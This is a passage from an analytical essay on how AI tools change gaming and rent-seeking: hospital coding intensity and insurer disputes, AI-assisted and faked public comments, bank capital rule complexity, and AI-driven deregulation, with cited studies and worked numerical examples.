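The share of admissions with an anaemia diagnosis tripled at the fast-rising hospitals, a rise of 8.3 percentage points, while the share with a transfusion rose by less than half a point. But these hospitals had started well below the others, so some of them may have been missing real cases. In early 2025 the other hospitals recorded about 7.5 anaemia diagnoses for every transfusion. At that ratio, the fast-rising hospitals would have diagnosed anaemia in about 9 per cent of admissions. By this rough measure, 5 points of the rise could be catching up, and about 3 points went beyond the other hospitals' ratio.

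One insurer also audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 per cent of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than a fifth of the cases met the clinical criteria. This is the strongest sign of upcoding in the analysis, though the insurer picked an extreme case and did the audit itself.

BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* puts the national cost at about $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The association says only that these sums "may be" tied to AI-enabled or more aggressive coding. Wennberg and colleagues give neither total and analysed only inpatient claims, so their work doesn't support the outpatient figure. They estimate that coding intensity accounted for about a fifth of a 9 per cent rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024.

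The analysis also has only indirect evidence of which hospitals used AI, from surveys, press releases and the timing of the increase. Earlier research cited by Wennberg and colleagues found that hospitals were already coding more cases as severe between 2012 and 2019, when people did the work by hand. AI may have sped up this trend, but the claims data alone can't show by how much.

In September 2026 BCBSA published a new estimate of $942 million in extra costs to its member companies between 2023 and 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), about 70 per cent of the extra costs came from secondary diagnoses, some of which software can pick out from a single laboratory result. Luke Chalker, who oversees data science at BCBSA, said that AI appears to be one of several factors contributing to coding intensity. The member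 companies cover about a third of Americans, so the total is less than $10 per person covered over the period.

### Were the old records incomplete?

Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker and that their records used to be incomplete. Companies that sell coding tools also point to years of poor documentation, LaPointe reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026). In the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *Payer study* (2026), the association's Shawn Stack points out that doctors often treat anaemia after childbirth with iron or observation, so the diagnosis can be correct even if the patient had no transfusion.

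The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved out of hospitals. It also cites a 5 per cent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are. But hospitals' billing codes determine that index, so it would rise whether patients became sicker or hospitals coded them more intensively.

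Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, asks why one hospital's coding would diverge from that of a similar hospital with similar patients. She accepts that some of the new codes may be correct but thinks upcoding is more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). But a hospital's coding would also diverge if it started to record everything that a similar hospital already recorded, at least until it caught up.

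Analysts at Trilliant Health found a shift to higher visit codes at six health systems that had announced AI scribes. They doubt that fraud explains it, arguing that this would take a conspiracy between software companies or doctors at unrelated organisations. Their argument is good against fraud but weak against gaming, because if several hospitals buy software that searches records for billable conditions, their codes will rise together without any conspiracy or false statement.

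Several tests could separate accurate coding from upcoding. A hospital could give the software to a randomly chosen half of its doctors, as Holmgren and colleagues recommend. Independent clinicians could then judge a sample of cases from both halves without seeing the billing codes. For anaemia, they could use blood test results, which don't depend on how the notes are written. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, suggest random audits that compare recordings of visits with the signed notes. Researchers could also check whether patients with newly recorded conditions fare as badly as patients who had the same diagnosis before AI was in use. If the newer patients do much better, the software is probably finding milder cases.

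Even if every code were correct, the dispute would not be fully settled. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but that some raise the payment without affecting the patient's care. Insurers also agreed to their prices when hospitals recorded fewer conditions. If every hospital now records everything, the same prices produce a larger total bill for the same care.

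### How insurers answer

In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and level 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher code, according to Dai and colleagues. UCSF's study ended in April 2025, before this change, so its finding that insurers did not refuse more claims from doctors with scribes may be out of date. Hospitals object that such programs force them to appeal for money they have earned, and that insurers often reverse the cuts. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn their policies after opposition from doctors and state regulators.

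An insurer can also cut the prices it pays all clinics, which puts pressure on those without AI. Suppose an insurer pays two clinics for 1,000 visits each. Both bill 600 visits at $100 and 400 at $140, so each receives $116,000. One then buys an AI scribe for $1,000 and bills 500 visits at the higher rate, which raises its revenue to $120,000. To keep its total spending unchanged, the insurer cuts all prices by 1.7 per cent. The clinic with the scribe now receives about $118,000 and the other about $114,000, although neither has changed its care.

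The second clinic therefore buys a scribe too. After another price cut, both are back at $116,000, less the $1,000 each pays for software. The software might still be worth buying if it saves doctors enough time, and Dai and colleagues cite evidence that scribes reduce burnout. But until the second clinic buys one, its lost revenue funds the first clinic's gains. Federal data suggest that hospitals without such tools are more often small, rural or independent.

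### More requests for approval

In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) brought together hospital groups, insurers, software companies, investors and federal officials. Its report, *Administrative AI* (2026), reports their discussion without naming the speakers. Participants from insurers said that coding intensity rose as soon as a hospital switched on its AI tools. Their accounts are useful because claims data arrive late, but they are not measurements, and many participants had money at stake.

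The workshop also discussed prior authorisation. Each round of a request costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30. AI can fill in the forms, draft the medical justification and write an appeal, while the insurer's AI sorts and assesses these submissions. Participants described "bot wars", in which automated systems exchange many more messages about each request. One person on the hospital side said the queue for human review kept growing because "bots don't get tired of asking questions".

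Cheaper handling can fail to save money if requests go through more rounds. Suppose a request used to take one round, which cost the two sides $70 in total. If AI cuts the cost of a round to $30 but the request now takes three rounds, the total rises to $90. Appeals could also multiply, because most Medicare Advantage appeals succeed at least in part, so one that costs almost nothing to write is usually worth sending.

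PHTI gives other reasons why it has found no system-wide saving. The software is expensive. AI has done little for the most costly requests, where doctors and insurers disagree about what the patient needs. Insurers' rules also differ widely. Four large insurers between them require approval for more than 5,000 procedures, but all four require it for only 3 per cent of those procedures.

Some of the money spent on prior authorisation prevents unnecessary treatment. By one estimate, the process reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5 per cent. If AI-written justifications persuade insurers to approve more requests, spending on care could rise too. Patients who need the treatment would benefit, but the rest of the extra spending would be wasted.

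### The money moved and the work used up

The $942 million is mostly a transfer. Insurers paid it to hospitals, but employers, workers and patients eventually cover it through higher premiums and larger shares of the bill. The waste is what both sides put into the dispute: software, coders and reviewers, and doctors' time spent on appeals.

No published figure shows how much of that effort AI has added. One company that sells coding software advertises a return of $5 for every $1 a hospital spends. If that were typical, and AI had caused the whole $942 million, hospitals would have spent about $190 million to get it. Insurers would also have spent money checking the claims. PHTI cites an estimate that administrative complexity wastes $266 billion a year in American healthcare, so AI tools that cut that waste by even 1 per cent would save far more than $190 million.

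Neither hospitals nor insurers think they are winning. Hospitals say they are losing (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). Nearly 70 per cent of the insurers in a PwC survey ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the three trends that would most inflate costs in 2027 (Olsen, 2026, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*). Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency in charge of Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs at first but save money in the long run (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

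Hospitals and insurers are still in dispute even with equal tools, because hospitals gain from each extra code and insurers from each extra refusal, as contest models would predict. An insurer's resistance to higher codes also depends on whose money is at stake. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for members with more recorded illnesses, so a fuller record raises the insurer's income. Medicare's advisory commission reported in 2025 that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. The doctor's software and the insurer's can both work towards a higher code in this program, at taxpayers' expense.

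Some newer tools try to prevent disputes by showing the doctor the insurer's rules during the visit. For example, a tool might show that the insurer will approve 12 sessions of physiotherapy immediately but requires more evidence for 18. In a pilot with the Cleveland Clinic, Optum reported 88 per cent fewer appeals over prescriptions and 68 per cent fewer refusals for missing information. These are the company's own figures. The tool helps least when the doctor and the insurer disagree about whether the patient needs the treatment.

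## Lobbying, public comments and planning objections

Spending on lobbying buys access to the people who decide, information that might persuade them, and the appearance of public support. AI makes the information and the appearance of support much cheaper to produce, but does little to reduce the cost of access. How much this matters depends on who receives the material. An agency's staff have to deal with the arguments in a comment, while a politician may also care how many people sent one.

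### What AI makes cheaper

Officials have little time for meetings and tend to give it to people they know. The lobbying firm Checkmate's revenue rose sharply in 2025 because of its ties to the president's circle, which AI agents cannot provide. If every company can send a polished briefing paper, a personal introduction may even become more valuable, because it gets officials to read that company's paper.

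Agents are much better at supplying information. They can follow hundreds of bills, find the clause that would hurt a particular company and write to the bill's sponsor about it. John Nay tested a simple version of this in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), using an OpenAI model to judge which bills in Congress mattered to which companies and draft letters asking for changes. The model did better than always guessing that a bill didn't matter, which its immediate predecessor had failed to do. HeraldNet's *How do we keep AI from speaking for us in government?* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 32,398 emails to legislative offices, and staff could not tell the AI-written ones from those by citizens. Both projects used models far weaker than today's.

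There is little public evidence of how much lobbying firms now use such tools. The best count of AI text in regulatory comments is small. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two recent proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, through the detector Pangram. It classified 131 as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. In one mixed filing, by a satellite company, the opening sections on ownership and licence deadlines looked human, and the AI text appeared mostly in later sections on technical and reporting rules. (A language model wrote the institute's own post about these results.)

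Most of the 144 comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. They therefore provide little evidence about campaigns that try to show mass support, where large volumes of AI text would be most useful.

### The vote on gas heaters in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules on gas heaters. The rules would have set targets for electric models, starting at 30 per cent of sales in 2027 and reaching 90 per cent by 2036, and charged a fee on gas ones. The district expected them to save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

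Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He has not said who paid for the campaign.

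Staff noticed that one message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and that several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. The district then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it.

The district is right that this is too few to draw a conclusion about the whole batch. Anywhere from 3 to 170 of the 172 people could have known nothing about their letters. A Sierra Club campaigner reached four more people on the list, and all four denied writing letters, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). That adds to the suspicion, but four is also a tiny sample, and the Sierra Club had supported the rules.

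CiviClick denies sending any email without the person's consent, and its chief executive denies that it used AI tools in this campaign. The company does offer clients software that asks people how an issue affects them and writes a personal message from the answers. It says it contacted more than half a million people in the region. If 4 per cent agreed to send a message, that would produce 20,000 genuine emails, so the number alone isn't proof that anybody faked them.

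Nobody has shown that the emails changed the vote, either. Unnamed agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, according to its story, reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but consultants have good reason to exaggerate their success. Evan George, who watched the meeting, recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes.

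Those members had other reasons to hesitate. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost. The local US attorney, a Trump appointee, had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had switched sides, and any one of these pressures alone could have prevented that.

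The evidence of misused names is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a platform called Speak4 sent emails to members of another air quality board. Reporters confirmed that at least ten of the emails went out without the named person's consent, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release. The senders asked for studies of the rules' economic effects, which the law already requires the district to carry out (CleanTechnica, 2026). Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but nobody has established whether AI wrote these emails.

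### Eighteen million fakes without modern AI

The largest known case of fake comments came five years before ChatGPT. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The agency received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021).

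Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake 2017 comments on net neutrality, or about 50 cents per comment, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. Marketing companies attracted people to their websites with free gifts, then used those people's identities on comments they had never seen (WBFO, 2021). Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and there were fake comments on both sides, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). A 19-year-old student was responsible for another 7.7 million, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*

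AI adds to the danger mainly by making every letter different. The lower cost of writing matters less, because at the 2017 price 20,000 fake comments would have cost only about $10,000, which is little for an industry fighting a rule that affects 10 million appliances. In *Why Do Agencies (Sometimes) Get So Much Mail?*, Judge-Lord (2021) used plagiarism-detection methods to trace millions of comments to the groups behind them, which worked because people in a campaign mostly send copies of the same text. An official who sees 20,000 copies of a letter knows that one organisation is behind them, but 20,000 letters that each describe a different family's heating bill look like the work of people writing independently.

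The 2017 case also shows that a huge number of comments can achieve little. According to HeraldNet, 98.5 per cent of the genuine comments favoured keeping the rules. The FCC, whose chairman wanted to repeal the rules, repealed them anyway.

### Counting comments or reading them

American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court can strike the rule down if they ignore important ones. But agencies don't have to do what most commenters want. Judge-Lord cites earlier research on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which found that the agency cited form letters less often than comments by lawyers and other professionals, and that form letters were less often followed by a change in policy.

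Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, looked for signs that the EPA counted comments as votes in 36 rulemakings from 2010 to 2022. They used a language model to match about 70,000 comments to the duties, limits and deadlines each one discussed, then checked whether the agency had revised those provisions in the final rule. If the EPA had been counting votes, it should have revised the provisions that commenters opposed more often than those they supported. It revised 62.3 per cent of the provisions that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 per cent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could be due to chance.

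Of the provisions that drew five or more commenters, 69.0 per cent changed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the rest. But this may only mean that controversial rules attract both comments and revisions. When Fan and Yao compared provisions within the same rule, the gap was smaller and no longer clear. Most of the provisions the EPA revised had drawn no comments at all. If comments have so little effect, a company gains little by sending more of them, however easy they are to produce. That fits the small sums companies spend on lobbying.

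Boards of politicians may respond differently. Judge-Lord points out that pollsters rarely ask about the details of a regulation, so comments are often officials' only information about what the public wants. A mayor who sits on an air quality board and has to face voters will probably take 20,000 angry emails more seriously than an EPA lawyer would. AI-written campaigns are therefore likely to do the most harm in local and state government, which also has the fewest staff to check the emails.

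Reading comments also takes less work than it used to. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled at a panel discussion covered by Government Executive (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. Agencies now use software for this. An official can answer a thousand comments that make the same point with one response, whereas a judge has to decide a thousand lawsuits separately. The work of processing a mass campaign therefore doesn't rise in proportion to the number of comments, unless AI also fills them with different arguments.

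### Objections to building projects

In Britain, a service called Objector offers people who dislike a nearby building project "policy-backed objections in minutes", according to a Guardian report quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The software scans the planning application for possible grounds of objection and ranks each as high, medium or low impact. It then writes an objection letter and a speech for the planning committee, and makes a video to influence councillors. Its founders, a couple in Kent, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours on the planning process when they opposed converting a building near their home into a mosque.

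Some of these objections will be useful. A neighbour may know that a field floods every winter, and can use the software to find the planning policy that makes this relevant. People could also decide to drop a hopeless objection after seeing its ranking. But an objector who wants to stop the project has reason to submit every ground on the list, and planning officers have to work through them all.

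Delay alone may be enough for such an objector. Suppose a developer has borrowed £2 million at 8 per cent interest to build houses. Each month the council spends considering extra objections costs the developer about £13,000 in interest, even if the council rejects them all. The neighbours pay almost nothing, and the people who would have lived in the houses are unlikely to know that they should write in support. The developer might agree to build fewer homes to avoid the delay, much as a company might settle a weak lawsuit to save legal fees.

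The Guardian reported warnings that AI-written objections could bring the planning system to a halt, but no figures yet show that they have slowed it down. The British government also plans to use AI to speed up planning decisions. As with hospitals and insurers, objectors and planners may both end up with better tools and more paperwork for each application.

### More voices, weaker signals

Small groups have the most to gain from cheap lobbying. Suppose a proposed rule would cost 30 boatyards $1,000 each. A $50,000 lobbyist would cost them more than the rule, but an agent could find the relevant clause, collect figures from all 30 yards and draft a comment for $100. If the agency wrote the rule with large ports in mind, without considering boatyards, the comment improves the rule. But the yards are seeking a rent if they want to be excused from cleaning up their own pollution.

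Fan and Yao's results suggest that the valuable part of commenting is finding the clause to contest. A 200-page proposal can contain hundreds of separate obligations, and they argue that the main inequality is in who has the resources to identify and contest the ones that matter. Ordinary people tend to send short comments, which experts often regard as uninformative. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages for this reason, and individuals had written about 80 per cent of them.

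In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked people to draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education, and their comments got higher ratings for quality. But it didn't help them understand the policy, and education remained the best predictor of understanding. Organisations that already know the rules may therefore gain more from the same tools, a possibility Arsenault and Kreps also raise.

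Judge-Lord found that public-interest groups, rather than companies, organised most of the comments that federal agencies received between 2005 and 2020, and that 100 organisations accounted for more than 80 per cent of them. Fake grassroots campaigns were rare. Before AI, running a mass campaign took staff, money and a long list of supporters. If agents replace much of this, smaller causes can compete with the big advocacy groups, and so can any company that wants to defeat a rule.

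This wider access also makes the number of letters a worse measure of public feeling. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the effort of commenting used to show officials what mattered to people. Suppose 200 people in a town hate a proposal enough to spend an evening writing to the council, 3,000 mildly dislike it and 5,000 mildly support it. If a letter takes an evening to write, the council receives 200. If a campaign firm finds all the opponents and software writes their letters in a minute, the council may receive 3,200, all from real people who oppose the proposal. The council will think the town is strongly opposed, although most people with a view are in favour.

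Cabaldon wrote a law, signed in September 2026, that bans people from using AI to fake somebody's participation in California government. People can still use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't send many more than a person ordinarily would, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The law targets forged letters and would do little about the 3,200 genuine ones.

Officials can find out what a town thinks in other ways. *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a disputed piece of land. A council could also poll randomly chosen residents, which would prevent a campaign from flooding the results. Without such methods, officials who stop trusting their mail will probably rely more on people they already know, just as employers on Freelancer.com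 relied more on reputation once anyone could write a good proposal. That would favour lobbyists with personal ties, and the boatyards' comment would go unread even if it were excellent.

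## Whether rules grow more complicated in response

When people game a rule, the authorities usually add to it, and people then game the additions. Bank regulation has followed this pattern for four decades, though much of the growth in law as a whole has other causes. AI makes complicated rules easier to deal with, which weakens one reason for keeping rules short, but it also makes them easier to simplify.

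### How a patch creates new edges

Suppose a port charges a $10,000 fee on every ferry with 100 seats or more, and operators respond by removing a seat. The port extends the fee to any boat with more than 200 square metres of deck, but exempts boats that mainly carry freight. Operators relabel part of the deck as freight space, so the port has to define freight. The rule now has three tests instead of one, and honest operators need advice on all three, while others can exploit the boundary of each.

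The American economist Edward Kane called this loop the *regulatory dialectic*. Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, describes a game in which regulators impose a rule, firms quickly find ways to avoid or soften it, and regulators respond much later. In his account, the game never settles down.

Regulators may also leave a loophole open after they have noticed it. American deposit insurance covers each depositor only up to a limit at any one bank. The company Promontory built a network that spread large deposits across many banks, so that one depositor could insure up to $50 million. More than 3,000 institutions joined. Kane argues that wide use creates a kind of squatter's right, because the authorities are reluctant to ban something so many firms rely on. If AI agents spread a scheme to thousands of users within weeks, many could come to rely on it before officials have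 studied it.

### From 30 pages to 616

Bank capital is mainly money that shareholders have put into a bank, and it absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Large banks prefer to hold little of it, partly because their creditors expect a government rescue and so lend to them cheaply. That expected rescue is a rent, and capital rules limit how much a bank can gain from it.

*The Evolving Complexity of Capital Regulation* (Herring, 2018) traces the rules from 1981, when American regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to total assets. The ratio treated all assets alike, so many banks replaced safe assets with riskier ones that paid more. In 1988 the Basel Committee, through which national banking regulators coordinate, began weighting assets by risk, and banks now needed capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted total. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full and required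 $8 million of capital, while a short-term loan of the same size to another bank counted at 20 per cent and required $1.6 million.

Under the first Basel agreement, a bank lending $100 million to the government of a developing country could save $6.4 million of capital by lending to a bank that the government owned instead. The committee's second agreement, Basel II, tried to close such gaps in 2004 by using credit ratings and banks' own models of risk. Haldane (2013), in *Self-Regulation's Last Stand?*, puts the number of risk weights at 5 under the first agreement and more than 200,000 under the second.

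Banks then gamed the models. Herring cites research showing that banks reported less risk once regulators let them use their own models, and that safer lending did not explain the drop. Weeks before it collapsed, the British mortgage lender Northern Rock received this permission and promptly announced a 30 per cent increase in its dividend.

Basel III followed the financial crisis of 2008. By Herring's count, the largest American banks ended up with 39 capital requirements, compared with three under the first Basel agreement. Banking groups continued to avoid the rules. *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm* (Cetorelli and Kundu, 2026) shows that they took equity out of their lightly regulated subsidiaries after Basel III took effect in the United States.

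Some of the complexity came from bargaining instead. In the 1980s, German regulators wanted only shareholders' equity to count as capital, while the French wanted to include long-term debt. The committee settled the argument by creating a second tier of capital with looser conditions. Herring also blames public consultation. Few people without money at stake can put in the work to study a complex proposal, so regulators hear mostly from banks and often meet their objections by adding special cases. AI could help by greatly reducing the work an independent economist needs to do to study the proposal.

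### Why a detailed rule can work worse

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, argue that bank regulators should prefer simple rules. They compare this to how a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that it always sees the frisbee at the same angle. Detailed rules cost more to apply, and they encourage people to concentrate on the small print. They can also fit the past too closely, because some patterns in a few years' data arise by chance and won't last.

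Haldane and Madouros, of the Bank of England, tested this on about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the crisis. Before the crisis, the banks that failed had about the same detailed, risk-weighted capital ratio as those that survived, but their plain ratio of capital to total assets was 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, the detailed ratio predicted failure better than the plain one. This may be because small banks' loans are easier to assess. But people can also game a simple rule, even though it is cheaper to follow. American banks already had to meet a plain ratio, which gave them a reason to choose riskier assets, as in the early 1980s. Many other countries did not enforce one, so the plain ratio may have predicted failure well among global banks partly because few of them had a reason to game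 it.

AI agents weaken the objection that detailed rules cost too much to apply. They help less with over-fitting, because they can't increase the number of past banking crises available as data. When Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with several indicators to samples of only 100 banks, it predicted failures less accurately than simply assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail.

### What page counts miss

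Haldane and Madouros report that the first Basel agreement had 30 pages, the second 347 and the third 616. The main American banking law of the Great Depression had 37 pages, and the one that followed the 2008 crisis had 848. When regulators had written only a third of the detailed rules required by the later law, those rules filled another 8,843 pages.

Other measures count restrictions, usually by tallying words like "shall" and "must". Mackinac Center's *Michigan can use artificial intelligence to improve lives* (2026) counts nearly 78,000 restrictions in the state's regulations, which contain more than four million words. Network studies record how often one provision refers to another and how many layers of sections and subsections a law has. Research described in Stanford Law School's *Legal Complexity Science* found strong growth in American and German federal law over about 25 years.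 The main cause was the expansion of the welfare state, supported by a growing tax system, so much of the new text probably exists to provide benefits rather than to stop gaming.

None of these measures shows what a rule costs people. A tax code can grow by a thousand pages that most households never need because they take a standard deduction. A short, vague rule can cost more in legal advice than a long one that answers common questions. American firms' spending on compliance grew half as fast as the economy between 2002 and 2014, even though Congress passed the 848-page banking law in that period. Page counts also weight an obsolete provision the same as one that thousands of companies dispute every year.

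### Why complexity lasts

Complicated rules persist partly because the people who approve them know less than the people who write them. In *The Common Determinants of Legislative and Regulatory Complexity*, Foarta and Morelli start from the premise that exemptions and special conditions can be worthwhile if they meet people's needs better and the benefit exceeds the extra administrative cost. But the drafter understands both the benefit and the cost better than anyone else involved.

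Suppose an official proposes an exemption worth £10 million to the businesses it covers, knowing that it will cost £15 million to administer. The minister thinks the cost is equally likely to be £4 million or £15 million, and approves the exemption because the expected cost of £9.5 million is less than the benefit. The businesses are pleased and the official looks responsive, but the country is £5 million worse off.

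The exemption also makes the next mistake more likely. Foarta and Morelli, in *Complexity and the Reform Process*, model how the complexity left by past reforms affects decision-makers' ability to judge new ones. In a later version of the paper, officials propose what will win approval instead of what they think best, and each complicated policy adds to the complexity of the law that later drafters work with. Unlike Kane, Foarta and Morelli find conditions under which this build-up stays within limits.

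Simplifying the law creates losers, who may be able to block it. They include the tax advisers in Max Molden's argument, who earn their living from complicated rules, and businesses that rely on exemptions. In *How Reform Happens*, Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer (2026) collected 3,590 successful and failed regulatory reforms from 189 countries. In their model, a reform's chances depend on how much society gains, how many people or bodies can veto it, and how much it costs to compensate the losers. AI could help a government estimate the gains and losses, but it would not remove anybody's veto.

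### Do the roads fill up?

Pessimists expect AI to make rules more complicated. If software handles complicated rules cheaply, fewer voters and businesses will complain about them, and legislators will lose a reason to keep them simple. Similarly, when a city widens a road, more people drive and the traffic can become as bad as before.

Suppose the most useful exemption from a tax is worth £12 million to the people it helps, the second is worth half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. If each exemption costs £4 million to administer and comply with, sensible legislators stop after three and the total cost is £12 million. If AI cuts the cost of each to £400,000, they stop after thirty, and the total is still £12 million.

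The benefits in this example still rise, from £22 million to about £48 million. The public gains if the exemptions reflect real differences between taxpayers, but if they are favours, other taxpayers pay the £48 million. Either way, the number of boundaries that people can game rises from three to thirty.

Bank regulation offers some historical evidence that rules grow more complicated. A clerk could work out a bank's capital requirement with pen and paper under the first Basel agreement, but not under the second. The quarterly return that the Federal Reserve required from American banking groups grew from 547 spreadsheet columns in 1986 to 2,271 in 2011. Cheap computing made such demands practical, although banks were also becoming more complicated.

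Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, expects AI to make agencies more active without making them more effective, because officials whose incentives haven't changed will use it to write better-looking justifications. Nick Caputo, whose essay Broughel was answering, replies that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to check what agencies do. Such checks would limit the problem Foarta and Morelli describe, as long as the minister's software can estimate costs as well as the drafter's.

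Optimists also expect AI to help governments simplify their rules. The National Academy of Public Administration suggests that rules in a form computers can read would make it easier to find duplication and review old rules.

More precise rules could reduce gaming in some cases. If the port charged $100 a seat instead of $10,000 at the hundredth seat, an operator who removed one seat would save only $100, because the charge would rise gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. But a more precise rule makes gaming easier when it adds another category, such as freight, that is charged differently.

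### Using AI to cut rules

The American government is trying to use AI to remove rules. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents for rescinding them. AI can also add text, and the Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules.

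An associate of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, built a tool called SweetREX and offered it to the federal housing department. Its reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describes a spreadsheet with one section of a regulation on each row. Staff review the proposed deletions and explain any changes, and a language model includes their explanations in the draft. Staff must make major revisions and additions in a separate document. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the unrestricted use of AI in rulemaking, says it is unclear whether the department used the tool.

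Deleting text does not necessarily simplify a rule. Removing twenty unused sections would shorten the rulebook but save almost nothing, while merging two conflicting definitions of freight might remove only a paragraph and end hundreds of disputes. If the port deleted its definition of freight to save space, it would reopen the loophole that the definition had closed.

Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations in push to save $1.5T* that the administration published a plan in July 2026 to cut or change 702 federal rules, which it projects will save $1.5 trillion. Its push to deregulate doesn't depend on AI. The Mackinac Center, which favours lighter regulation, says some states have used AI to trim their rules. To show that these cuts simplified anything, researchers would need to compare time spent on compliance and the number of disputes before and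 after them. Evidence about statutes drafted by AI is even scarcer.

Agencies must also justify their decisions to the courts. Former federal officials warn that judges could overturn actions prepared with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. If a court reversed a repeal, companies that had already paid to adapt to it would have to adapt to the old rule again. Tech Policy Press's *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* reports that Department of Transportation staff fear their job will become proofreading. Tired proofreaders may not realize why an odd-looking clause was there.

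### Who gains when both sides speed up

Suppose a tax loophole costs the government £10 million for every month it is in use. Tax planners need 24 months to find it and start using it, and the government needs another 24 to close it. The planners then start looking for the next one. A loophole is therefore in use half the time, at an average cost of £60 million a year.

| | Months to find | Months to repair | Share of time open | Average yearly loss | Repairs in 12 years |
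|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 | 24 | 50% | £60 million | 3 |
| Both four times as fast | 6 | 6 | 50% | £60 million | 12 |
| Only planners four times as fast | 6 | 24 | 80% | £96 million | about 5 |
| Only government four times as fast | 24 | 6 | 20% | £24 million | about 5 |
| Planners 24 times as fast, government twice as fast | 1 | 12 | 92% | £111 million | about 11 |

If both sides speed up equally, the government loses as much revenue as before, but it adds twelve patches to the law in the time it used to add three. Honest taxpayers have to deal with all of them.

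The last row is the most worrying, and it resembles what Kane (1981) expected from rapid technological change. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, he argued that managers of American banks adapted to such change better than their regulators did, so avoidance came sooner and the official response came later. AI can search for a loophole overnight, but a legislature still has to debate and vote on a fix. In the simulation that set an AI tax planner against an AI auditor, the advantage shifted back and forth, but neither had to wait for a legislature to act.

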